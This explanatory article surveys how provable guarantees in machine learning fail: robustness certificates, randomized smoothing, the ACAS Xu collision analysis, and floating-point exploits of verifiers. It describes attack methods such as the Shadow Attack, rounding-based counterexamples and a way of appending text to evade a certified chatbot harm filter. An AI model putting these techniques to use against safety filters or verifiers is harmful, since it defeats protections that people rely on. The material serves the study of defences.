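# How provable safety guarantees in machine learning fail when their assumptions break

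## What a provable guarantee says and how it can mislead

A provable guarantee in machine learning is a theorem that a system has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, so engineers mostly judge them by testing, which covers only the cases somebody thought to run. A theorem also covers untested cases, as long as they satisfy its assumptions, which is why it appeals to anyone building a medical predictor or a self-driving car.

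Several fields produce such theorems. Certified robustness guarantees that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as images into categories, will choose the same category when an attacker alters the input by less than a fixed amount. Differential privacy limits how much the published result of a computation can depend on any one person's record. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep a system that learns by trial and error out of forbidden states. For automated cars, engineers have derived following distances that prevent a car from hitting the one ahead, provided both cars brake and react as expected. In each field, the protection has sometimes failed even though the theorem was correct. These failures matter for "guaranteed safe AI", a more ambitious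 plan whose supporters want proofs of safety for very capable general systems.

### The conditional form

A provable guarantee has the form "if A, then P", where A stands for the assumptions and P for the property. A weaker version is "if A, then P with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is a small number such as 0.01.

Take a robot arm whose hand must stay inside a box. The hand has a mass of 2 kg, slides along a rail, and starts each move at rest in the middle, 0.3 m from either wall. The controller lets the motor push for at most 0.2 seconds and then applies a brake that slows the hand at 5 m/s². According to its data sheet, the motor never pushes harder than 10 newtons. Force divided by mass gives an acceleration a of at most 5 m/s². If the push lasts t seconds and the brake slows the hand at rate b, the hand travels at most

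d = at²/2 + (at)²/2b

which here comes to 0.1 m of pushing and 0.1 m of braking. The hand stops within 0.2 m of the middle, so it never reaches a wall. That holds for every push the data sheet allows, and nobody had to try them all.

Suppose the data sheet is wrong. If the motor can deliver 14 newtons, the same formula gives 0.34 m and the hand can hit the wall. At 12 newtons it gives 0.26 m, and the hand stays in the box although the assumption is false. The theorem remains true in both cases, because "if A, then P" applies only when A holds. A guarantee whose assumption is false is void, but the system may still be safe. At 12 newtons the spare 10 cm protects the hand, and with a 14-newton motor the operators may never run it at full power. In either case, they can no longer rely on the proof as a reason to expect safety. A critic who finds a false assumption has therefore defeated the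 argument for safety, but still has to show separately that something bad can happen. Likewise, ten years without an accident with a 12-newton motor do not restore the guarantee.

The motor's force is only the most visible part of A, which also includes the brake, the mass and the timer. A worn brake that slows the hand at 2 m/s² lets it travel 0.35 m even if the motor behaves as assumed. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) similarly describes security proofs as establishing particular properties within a particular model, if particular assumptions are met.

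### Faulty proofs, false assumptions and wrong properties

A guarantee can let people down in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

The proof may be wrong. If the engineer had forgotten the braking distance, the result would have been 0.1 m, and a box with walls at 0.15 m would have looked safe. Böhme cites Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who found incorrect proofs in published cryptography. Often a program called a verifier does the proving, and its results can be trusted only if it is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false statement. Computer-made proofs can be too long for anyone to read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives a standard solution, which is to check the proof with a second program that is small enough to be verified more easily. A careful reader can at least find errors of this kind in the proof or the code.

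Rereading a proof does not show whether its assumptions are true of the real system. If a safety proof for a robot arm assumes something about the motor, someone has to measure the motor to check that assumption.

Even when the proof is right and the assumptions hold, P may not be what people wanted. For example, the hand may stay in the box while the elbow swings out and hits someone. The formal statement of P is called the specification, and *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) shows how easily it can go wrong, using a program that factors numbers. The specification reads: given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14, expects 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. Banning 1 still allows −1 and −14. Nancy Leveson, who studies software accidents, wrote in a column quoted by egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing, that "virtually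 all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Her claim is sweeping and concerns conventional software, but it should worry anyone who spends all their effort on the proof.

The same failure can sometimes be classed as either a false assumption or a wrong property. Böhme gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof established that seL4 keeps secrets from programs that should not have them. Spectre appeared four years later. It attacks processors that run ahead by guessing which instructions come next, and it works out secret data from the small differences in timing that the guesses leave. Böhme counts this as a missing property, since nobody had required that running time be independent of secrets. One could equally attribute the failure to the false assumption that timing carries no information.

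*Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) shows how an assumption can be moved into the property being proved. Instead of proving P, one proves "either the hardware has failed, or P", which is logically the same as "if the hardware works, then P". Ladkin insists that this is more than a trick, because it determines who should fix a failure. If the combined statement is true but P is false, the hardware has failed, and calling the programmers would not help. Rewording the property does not make P any more likely, however, and a customer who hears only that "the specification has been proved" would do well to ask how many such clauses it contains.

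### Always, probably, or on average

Guarantees also differ in how strong they are when every assumption is true. The arm has a worst-case guarantee that no permitted push takes the hand out of the box. A high-probability guarantee might be that the hand stays inside for a whole shift with probability at least 99%. An on-average guarantee might be that the hand leaves the box in at most one move in a thousand, averaged over all its moves.

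A robot arm's chance of failure per shift is easy to confuse with its chance of failure per move, but the difference is large. At 1,000 moves a shift, a 1% chance per move allows ten failures a shift on average, while a 1% chance per shift allows about one failing shift in a hundred. The probability in a guarantee also often refers to the data the engineers happened to collect. For example, the arm's failure rate may be guaranteed to be below one in a thousand with 95% probability over the draw of the test moves. If the draw was unlucky, the certificate (the guarantee issued for this one arm) is wrong, and it stays wrong however long the arm runs.

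A low average failure rate can hide a high failure rate in rare situations. Suppose a robot hand fails once per thousand moves overall, and all the failures happen in the 1% of moves when it carries a heavy tool. It then fails in one out of ten moves with the tool.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the average for a neural network N as

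G = Σ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} · O(x)

Here f(x) is the right answer for input x, 1{…} equals 1 when the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. G is the chance of failure on a random demand, a measure that industrial safety standards already use. But O is also an assumption. If the factory changes its product and heavy-tool moves go from 1% to 20%, the same arm's failure rate rises from one in a thousand to one in fifty.

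Bensalem and colleagues nevertheless recommend statistical guarantees for learned components, for practical reasons. Worst-case verification methods could handle only limited numbers of neurons or changeable inputs, and failures in neural networks are so easy to find that a perfect network for a real task seems unlikely. These are fair reasons for accepting a weaker guarantee, but statistical guarantees replace assumptions about physical limits, such as the motor's force, with assumptions about how often things happen, which are no easier to check.

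### Proofs about models and the machines they describe

In the 1980s, computer scientists argued at length about what a proof guarantees for an ordinary program and how it can mislead. Smith's paper, written for a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war, begins with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. According to another account, *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, the commanding officer needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false.

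Smith thought a proof of correctness would not have helped. Engineers base both a program and its specification on the same model of the world, and a proof compares the program with the specification. If nobody put the moon in the model, it is missing from both, and the proof still succeeds. Smith therefore wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". Simulation has the same problem, because engineers build the simulator from the model as well. Smith wrote that "we have no theory" of the relation between the model and the world. He did grant that trying to write a proof exposes many bugs, since it forces people to spell out their model.

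The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a machine has physical effects, which nobody can know by deduction alone. He concluded that a completely reliable general method of guaranteeing what programs will do "is not even a theoretical possibility". His target was Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who had called programming an exact science in which all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. But in another passage, reprinted in *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012), Hoare made the guarantee conditional on the hardware, saying that confidence in a verified system is "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

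The replies were fast and angry. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), a letter with ten signatories, protested that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and the Boolean function that describes it is too small to matter, and that anyone who denies the connection makes physical science impossible too. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, makes the same case from the history of physics. Newton proved theorems about a model that fails for electrons and black holes but is accurate enough to land people on the moon. On Paulson's reading, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary, and the people behind seL4 do not. They still test the code that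 the proof assumes is correct (A) and whether the interface is the one they intended (P).

Fetzer's argument seems to fail, because it would also rule out calculations about bridges and satellites, which plainly work. Smith's point holds up better. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise sided with the verifiers on programs but conceded most of what Smith had asked for. He admitted that there is usually no way to prove that the "if" part of a theorem holds in the world. This hardly matters for the computer itself, because people built the machine and understand it. The surroundings and the users are much harder to model, and Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake" by comparison. Ladkin found an exception in programs whose whole task is mathematical, such as computing a greatest common divisor, because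 they have no surroundings to get wrong. An image classifier is at the opposite end, since its task is defined by whatever pictures people will give it.

Barwise also gave a reason why engineers succeed with slightly false assumptions. If the world is "continuous enough", axioms that are nearly true lead to conclusions that are nearly true. In the robot arm example, two extra newtons change the result by about six centimetres. Software often lacks this continuity. Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The success of bridge-builders is a good reason to trust a proof with an imperfect model only if small errors in the assumptions make small differences to the result. For a trained neural network, somebody would have to show this in addition to the proof itself.

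## When the property proved is not the property wanted

Small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. An input that an attacker has slightly altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. The tutorial *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) shows a stop sign that a network takes for a yield sign after changes too faint for a person to notice. Attackers who know the network's parameters can find such changes by calculating how each pixel affects the output, then shifting all the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error.

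Engineers first defended networks by training them on adversarial examples. This helps, but when an attack then fails, nobody can tell whether the network is robust or the attack was weak. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences. Certified robustness was an attempt to end this cycle of new defences and stronger attacks. For a given input x, a certificate guarantees that the classifier returns the same class for every input less than some distance r from x. These inputs form a ball around x, and the proof assumes that the attacker can only use inputs inside it. This assumption about what the attacker can do is called the threat model. The guarantee covers every attack within the ball, including those not yet invented.

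To measure the distance between two images, researchers usually treat each image as a list of colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference, so a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 levels on the original 0-to-255 scale.

### Randomized smoothing step by step

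The best-known way to produce certificates for large networks is randomized smoothing. Lécuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that it can justify. The method starts with any classifier f. To classify an image x, it makes many copies, adds random noise to every colour value of each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the class that comes up most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The majority vote defines a new, "smoothed" classifier g:

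g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

An attacker who alters x slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. To turn this into a radius, suppose there are two classes and f assigns class A to a share p of the cloud around x. We then need to work out how far A's share could fall when the attacker shifts the image by a distance d.

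Cohen and colleagues answer by finding the worst classifier that is consistent with p. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with class A on the near side. For a share p of the cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The shift brings the cloud closer to the boundary by d, and A's share falls to

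Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. Class A still wins as long as this share exceeds one half, which is true whenever d is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Any other classifier with the same p loses fewer votes, so R is a safe radius for all of them. With more than two classes, the formula becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound on the top class's share of the votes and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's.

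With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A shift of length 1 leaves class A with at least 63% of the vote, while a shift of length 1.16 produces a tie in the worst case.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 fresh ones to count how often the network picks it, then compute a lower bound on p that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If the bound is no higher than one half, the method abstains. A smoothing certificate is therefore a guarantee that holds with high probability over the random draw of the noise. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% error rate is too high where security has to be absolute. The sampling is also slow. In 2019, certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized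 Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation and is nearly ten times as fast.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which is rare and convenient. It wrongly treats the computer's arithmetic as exact, but little else in the assumptions A can fail, and the difficulty lies instead in the property P.

A radius of 1.16 is small. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Brightening a whole 224-by-224 colour image by one level changes each of its 150,528 colour values by 1/255, which moves the image a distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. No viewer would notice the difference, and the classifier very probably returns the same class, but the certificate does not cover the brightened image.

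Certifying a larger radius lowers accuracy. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the sampling procedure cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 when the noise level σ is 0.5. Brightening the image by two levels moves it 3.04, which is beyond that limit. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers got 49% of test images right with a certified radius of at least 0.5, but only 12% with a radius of at least 3. Accuracy on ordinary images was 67% with the noise used for the smaller radius and 44% with the noise used for the larger one.

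### Bound propagation

Bound propagation produces certificates without sampling. It starts with the range of values each input could take under attack and calculates, layer by layer, the range each neuron could reach. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class still exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the limit can change the answer.

Suppose an input value lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The output of a neuron that doubles it and adds 1 must lie between 1.8 and 2.2. Now suppose two neurons both copy the input and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2 because they don't include the fact that the two neurons are always equal. This method is called an over-approximation because its ranges contain every value the network can produce, and usually others. Over many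 layers, the ranges can become too wide to certify anything. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certificates in general as sound but not complete, since a missing certificate does not prove that an attack exists.

Engineers have to train the network specifically to keep the ranges narrow, and the calculation takes a lot of time and memory. A related method builds networks whose output can change by only a bounded amount for each unit of change in the input. *LipNeXt* extends this method to networks with a billion parameters, so deterministic certificates are no longer limited to small models.

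### Certificates for wrong and attacked inputs

All these methods prove that the classifier's label cannot change inside a ball. To be secure, the classifier also needs the label at the centre to be correct, every image in the ball to have that same true label, and the attacker to stay inside the ball, none of which the theorem proves.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, whether or not the predicted class is correct. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with probability 0.75. Every input gets a certificate of radius 0.34, for noise with standard deviation 0.5, but the accuracy is terrible. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves that a classifier that always returns the most common class can reach any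 average certified radius, a score used to compare smoothing methods, if it samples enough noisy copies of each input.

Researchers can avoid counting certified but wrong answers as successes by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images whose answer is both certified and correct. This measure requires known labels, which someone running the classifier on new images doesn't have. They see only the predicted class and the certified radius.

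Attacked images can get certificates too. Suppose an attacker moves a picture of a cat by a distance of 3, the classifier labels the altered picture "dog", and the altered picture gets a certificate of radius 1.16. The certificate is valid, because the classifier labels every picture within 1.16 of the altered one "dog". The original cat is further away than that. If the attacker had moved it by only 1 and the altered picture had the same certificate, the original would also have been labeled "dog", so the attack would not have changed the label. A certificate therefore rules out successful attacks shorter than its radius, even when the defender never sees the original, but it doesn't protect against longer ones or show whether someone has tampered with the picture.

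Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. That seems slightly too strong, since they accept that the prediction will hold if the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance, but a defender rarely knows this. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and they advise showing certificates only to trusted users.

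*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its detector rejects images that lie too close to a boundary between classes, and it provably catches some attacks within a declared distance. However, it also rejects some clean images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a detector for a network with adversarial training rejected 4% of clean images at a declared distance of 0.05 and 32% at 0.5. The higher rate would be acceptable only to an operator who was very worried about attacks.

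### Small changes that alter the right answer

A certificate also causes trouble if its ball contains images that deserve different labels. The certificate proves that the classifier gives every image in the ball the same label, so the classifier must be wrong about some of them.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They took a model that Zhang and colleagues had certified as correct on at least 87% of test images, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 40% of the range from black to white. They then looked for changes within this limit that would turn one digit into another. Their program took a digit, searched the training images of other digits for the one that matched it best after small rotations and shifts, and moved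 the original towards that image as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the altered images.

People agreed on a new digit for 37 of the program's 100 altered images and for 88% of the handmade ones. The certified model still gave the original label to 96% of the program's images, and its labels matched people's judgement on only 63% of them. On the handmade images, its labels matched on 12%. Tramèr and colleagues stress that Zhang's proof is mathematically correct. The model kept labelling an image as a 3, as the proof required, even after the changes had turned it into a 5.

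Lowering the limit from 0.4 to 0.3 helps, since the program then changed people's judgement in 21% of cases instead of 37%. But on those images an undefended network matched people's judgement 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never did. Here the defence made the classifier worse at detecting changes that matter.

No single radius solves the problem for photographs either. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a hermit crab in a picture with a strawberry, then added invisible random noise of exactly the same ℓ2 length to the original. A classifier that is stable at that distance must miss the strawberry, but without that stability it may react to the noise. They also prove that building a distance measure that always agrees with people about which images belong together is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with such a measure could label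 a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. A fully correct specification of robustness would therefore require a solution to the classification problem itself. Image labels are also far simpler to define than the harms that a specification for general AI would have to cover.

The MNIST experiment used an unusually large limit on an unusually simple task because researchers could train strongly robust models only in that setting. Later work found a milder version of the problem at the limits in common use. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong attacks of up to 8/255 per colour value. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with larger models and more data. In a small study, they estimated that people would also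 score about 90% on attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer fitted its original label. A model that scored 100% on this benchmark would therefore be mislabelling some images.

With language models, too, the certified radius can be too large. Delattre and Cao describe a certified filter by Kumar and colleagues that protects a chatbot from harmful requests disguised by extra text. The filter checks the whole request and every version with up to d words or word-fragments removed from the end. If it recognises a harmful request without added text, it will also recognise that request with any d fragments added to the end. But *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that four added fragments can turn a request for bomb-making instructions into one that ends "Do not answer this", which a reader could reasonably call harmless.

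### Large changes that nobody notices

Attackers have no reason to stay inside the ball. Its radius is meant to approximate "changes that people will not notice", but the brightened photograph showed that it does this poorly. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploits this weakness with the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are large in total but smooth, with similar shifts in red, green and blue, so that the result looks like a slight difference in lighting. The attack also tries to get the altered image certified. Smoothing assigns a large radius when nearly all of an image's noisy copies land in the same class, so the attack searches for an image whose copies nearly all land in the same wrong class, rather than pushing one image just across the boundary between classes.

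On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. The strictest version of the attack, which changes all three colours identically, succeeded on 98.5% of the images that the classifier had labelled. In one ImageNet example, the classifier mislabelled a black swan as a hook and issued a large certificate. The average radii on ImageNet were about equal at noise of 0.25, but at 0.5 the attacked images averaged 0.38, compared with 0.61 for natural ones. Ghiasi and colleagues' remark that attacked images get larger certificates on average therefore holds for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet at higher noise. The attack still worked there, but a suspicious operator might have noticed the smaller radii.

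Networks certified by bound propagation were also vulnerable. With a limit of 8/255, small models gave a correct answer with a certificate for about 28% of natural images, and a wrong answer with a certificate for about 33% of attacked images. These certificates were all valid, because the network gave the same label to every image within 8/255 of the attacked image. The attack succeeded because it changed the original image by more than 8/255.

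Training methods have improved on those used for the classifiers that Ghiasi and colleagues mainly attacked. When they tested one improvement, a smoothed classifier with adversarial training, the average radius for natural images rose to 0.60, but attacked images still averaged 0.65. More recent methods such as *LipNeXt* and Laplace-bridged smoothing have made certificates stronger or less computationally demanding, but the certificates still cover only changes within a set distance of the original image. Cullen and colleagues add that rotating or shifting an image usually falls outside such limits, and that a certificate for one kind of distance can shrink sharply when converted to another.

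### What a narrow certificate is worth

Cullen and colleagues accept the obvious reply that partial protection is still protection. A certificate rules out every attack within its radius. This is useful because, as the history of broken defences shows, defenders without certificates could not be sure of withstanding even small changes. The certified ball also suits some uses that involve no attacker. For example, if an instrument's error never exceeds a known amount, a certificate with a larger radius guarantees that measurement error cannot change the answer.

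They worry that people will hear "guaranteed" and stop looking for other attacks, which they call security theatre. That is a prediction about human behaviour, which mathematics cannot settle. But even users who understand the limits have to consider what they give up for the certificate and what attackers will do instead. The ImageNet classifiers with larger certificates were less accurate on ordinary pictures. If an attacker can switch to a lighting change that works almost every time, the defender has given up accuracy and gained little. The same certificate could be worth the lost accuracy where larger changes would alert a human reviewer or take the attacker real effort.

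### Collision avoidance one step at a time

The same problem arose in an aircraft system that faced no attacker. ACAS X is a family of systems under development that warn of approaching aircraft and advise a manoeuvre. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, advises turns. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily thinned table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space.

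The early prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft are at the same height. Each network takes in the distance between the aircraft, two angles and both speeds. Once a second, the system picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

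These networks are small and their purpose is important, so they became a favourite test for verifiers. Reluplex was the first program to verify them, against ten properties. One property requires the network to advise a turn when the other aircraft (the intruder) is directly ahead and approaching. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) turned the ten properties into 186 test problems and gave each program 116 seconds per problem, whereas the original proofs had taken from seconds to days. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses one of the properties to compare methods.

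Each property concerns a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advice, because every turn changes the positions and angles that the network receives a second later. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) state in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that analyzing the network alone cannot justify the safety of the whole system, since it leaves out the physics.

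Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, included the aircraft's motion and tried to prove that collisions were impossible. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder never turns. A real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

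Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as any situation in which the aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. Aviation calls this a near mid-air collision. They divided all such situations into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and which of those positions would have produced the necessary advice, then repeated the step. If no possible earlier positions remained, the group was unreachable. If they reached a starting position with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, they had found a route to a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they analysed a quantized version of the system, which rounds positions, speeds and angles to a grid before passing them to the networks. They then replayed any collision on the original networks.

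They usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one of these collisions, the aircraft with the system flies at 114 feet per second (about 125 km/h) and the intruder comes from behind at 1,100 feet per second (about 1,200 km/h). The aircraft start 61,462 feet apart at the same height, and the slower one has already cleared the intruder's path. The starting positions and speeds in the paper imply that they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if neither turned. For the first few seconds the system advises no action. At a distance of about 54,500 feet it advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns for almost a minute, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

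Testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number the networks' developers had used in their evaluation. They found an average of about 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same height, and 0.07 when one was climbing or descending towards the other. Trying to prove the right property was a much better way to find failures.

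Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the speed of the aircraft carrying the system. The networks were meant to work at speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second. A check of 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes, proved that the quantized version, which rounds its inputs, was safe between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). The original networks had a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof covers only the fastest part of the intended range, and Bak and Tran warn that it does not show the original networks to be safe even at those speeds.

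Proofs about single pieces of advice therefore could not establish that these early prototype networks avoided collisions, even under idealized conditions. Because the networks were a prototype and some of the speeds are extreme, the result does not show that any aircraft in service is dangerous.

Single-step properties can be enough if they are derived from the physics. Teuber and colleagues start with a proof that identifies a set of safe situations and, for each one, the manoeuvres that keep the aircraft inside the set. They then try to prove that the network always picks one of these manoeuvres. If it does, an aircraft that starts inside the set is still there after one step, and so after any number of steps. For the vertical version of the system, which advises climbing or descending, they proved safety without a time limit in some scenarios. In others the proof failed, and their program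 listed all the regions in which the network could choose an unsafe manoeuvre.

Christensen and colleagues instead keep a small network that agrees with the table in at least 97% of cases and store the remaining cases separately. The aircraft checks the stored cases first and uses the network only if none matches. On simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical systems, the combination matches the table at every point of the grid, as guidelines from the European aviation regulator require. Engineers can check this exhaustively, which is an advantage over testing. But the property checked is agreement with the table, so any unsafe advice in the table will also appear in the certified system.

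## When the program that runs is not the one in the proof

Most certificates for neural networks assume exact arithmetic. Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. The guarantee therefore does not strictly apply to the network that runs, though that network may still behave as certified. Rounding changes a network's answer only if the error exceeds the margin between that answer and the next best one, and most verifiers do not check whether it does. A similar mismatch in differential privacy arose because the program selected training data differently from the way the proof assumed, not because of rounding.

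### A sum that depends on its order

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision keeps 24 and double precision keeps 53. The number 16,777,216 (2²⁴) fits into single precision, but 16,777,217 needs a 25th digit, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

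(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Suppose a classifier reports a stop sign whenever the score 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5 is positive. In exact arithmetic the score is 0.5, so a proof that the classifier reports the sign would be correct. A computer working from left to right in single precision gets −0.5 and misses the sign.

Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, but they add up thousands of products and round along the way. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that the order of these additions depends on the hardware and software, and can even vary from run to run on parallel processors. The resulting differences in rounding can change the predicted class when the top two scores are almost equal, but not when one class is clearly ahead.

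### Counterexamples in the last decimal places

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for such near-ties. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning one that is supposed to either prove a property or produce a counterexample. Complete verifiers leave no safety margin, so a tiny error can make the answer wrong. Jia and Rinard used two small image classifiers, one for MNIST digits, where each pixel could change by at most 0.1, and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, where each colour value could change by at most 2/255.

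Jia and Rinard dimmed a certified test image until lowering its brightness by another ten-millionth would have made it lose its certificate. They then used MIPVerify to find the altered image, within the limit, that came closest to changing the label. They made tiny random changes to that image, still within the limit, until the program running the network gave another label. They tried this on 32 images of digits and 32 photographs, with five common implementations of the same network. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. Each implementation failed at least once, and one that is faster but makes larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 failures.

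These counterexamples contradict only the certificates of images that Jia and Rinard had dimmed for the purpose, not those of the original test images. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, found counterexamples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images. They started with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, so a simple formula gives the exact distance R from an image to the boundary. They moved the image towards the boundary by the computed R, then searched thousands of neighbouring floating-point values for one that was no further away than R but had the other label. With neural networks, they moved an image in small steps until its label changed, then checked whether a verifier would certify the distance they had moved it. If it did, the moved image was a counterexample.

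Attacks produced false certificates for 44 of 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of MNIST digits, with success rates of up to 23%. For an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons, a complete verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 attacked images, or 16%. The rate was 61% for a network restricted to positive weights. β-CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a tiny network. Attacks on randomized smoothing succeeded up to 21% of the time, although its certificates allow for an error rate of only 0.1%.

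These percentages probably overstate the problem, because Jin and colleagues measured the distance between the images in ordinary floating-point arithmetic too. Rounding can make an altered image seem inside the radius when it is outside. When they used an upper limit on the true distance instead, they still found counterexamples for 11 of the 45 linear classifiers, but the highest success rate was 0.16%. They didn't run this stricter test on neural networks.

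An attacker would also gain very little from most of these counterexamples, because someone who can change an image by exactly R can usually change it by R plus a ten-trillionth, where no certificate applies. Both groups argue that engineers still cannot solve the problem by certifying a slightly larger radius than they need, because nothing guarantees that the error is small. Jin and colleagues report that it is easy to construct a linear classifier with counterexamples even after subtracting 0.1 from the computed radius.

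### Networks built to exploit rounding

Rounding errors are a more serious threat if the attacker supplies the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, demonstrated this on Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which uses exact fractions and whose code they had proved correct. Murray took their MNIST classifier, added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer, and set the next layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel. In single precision, adding a million to a small number rounds away its last digits, just as adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged.

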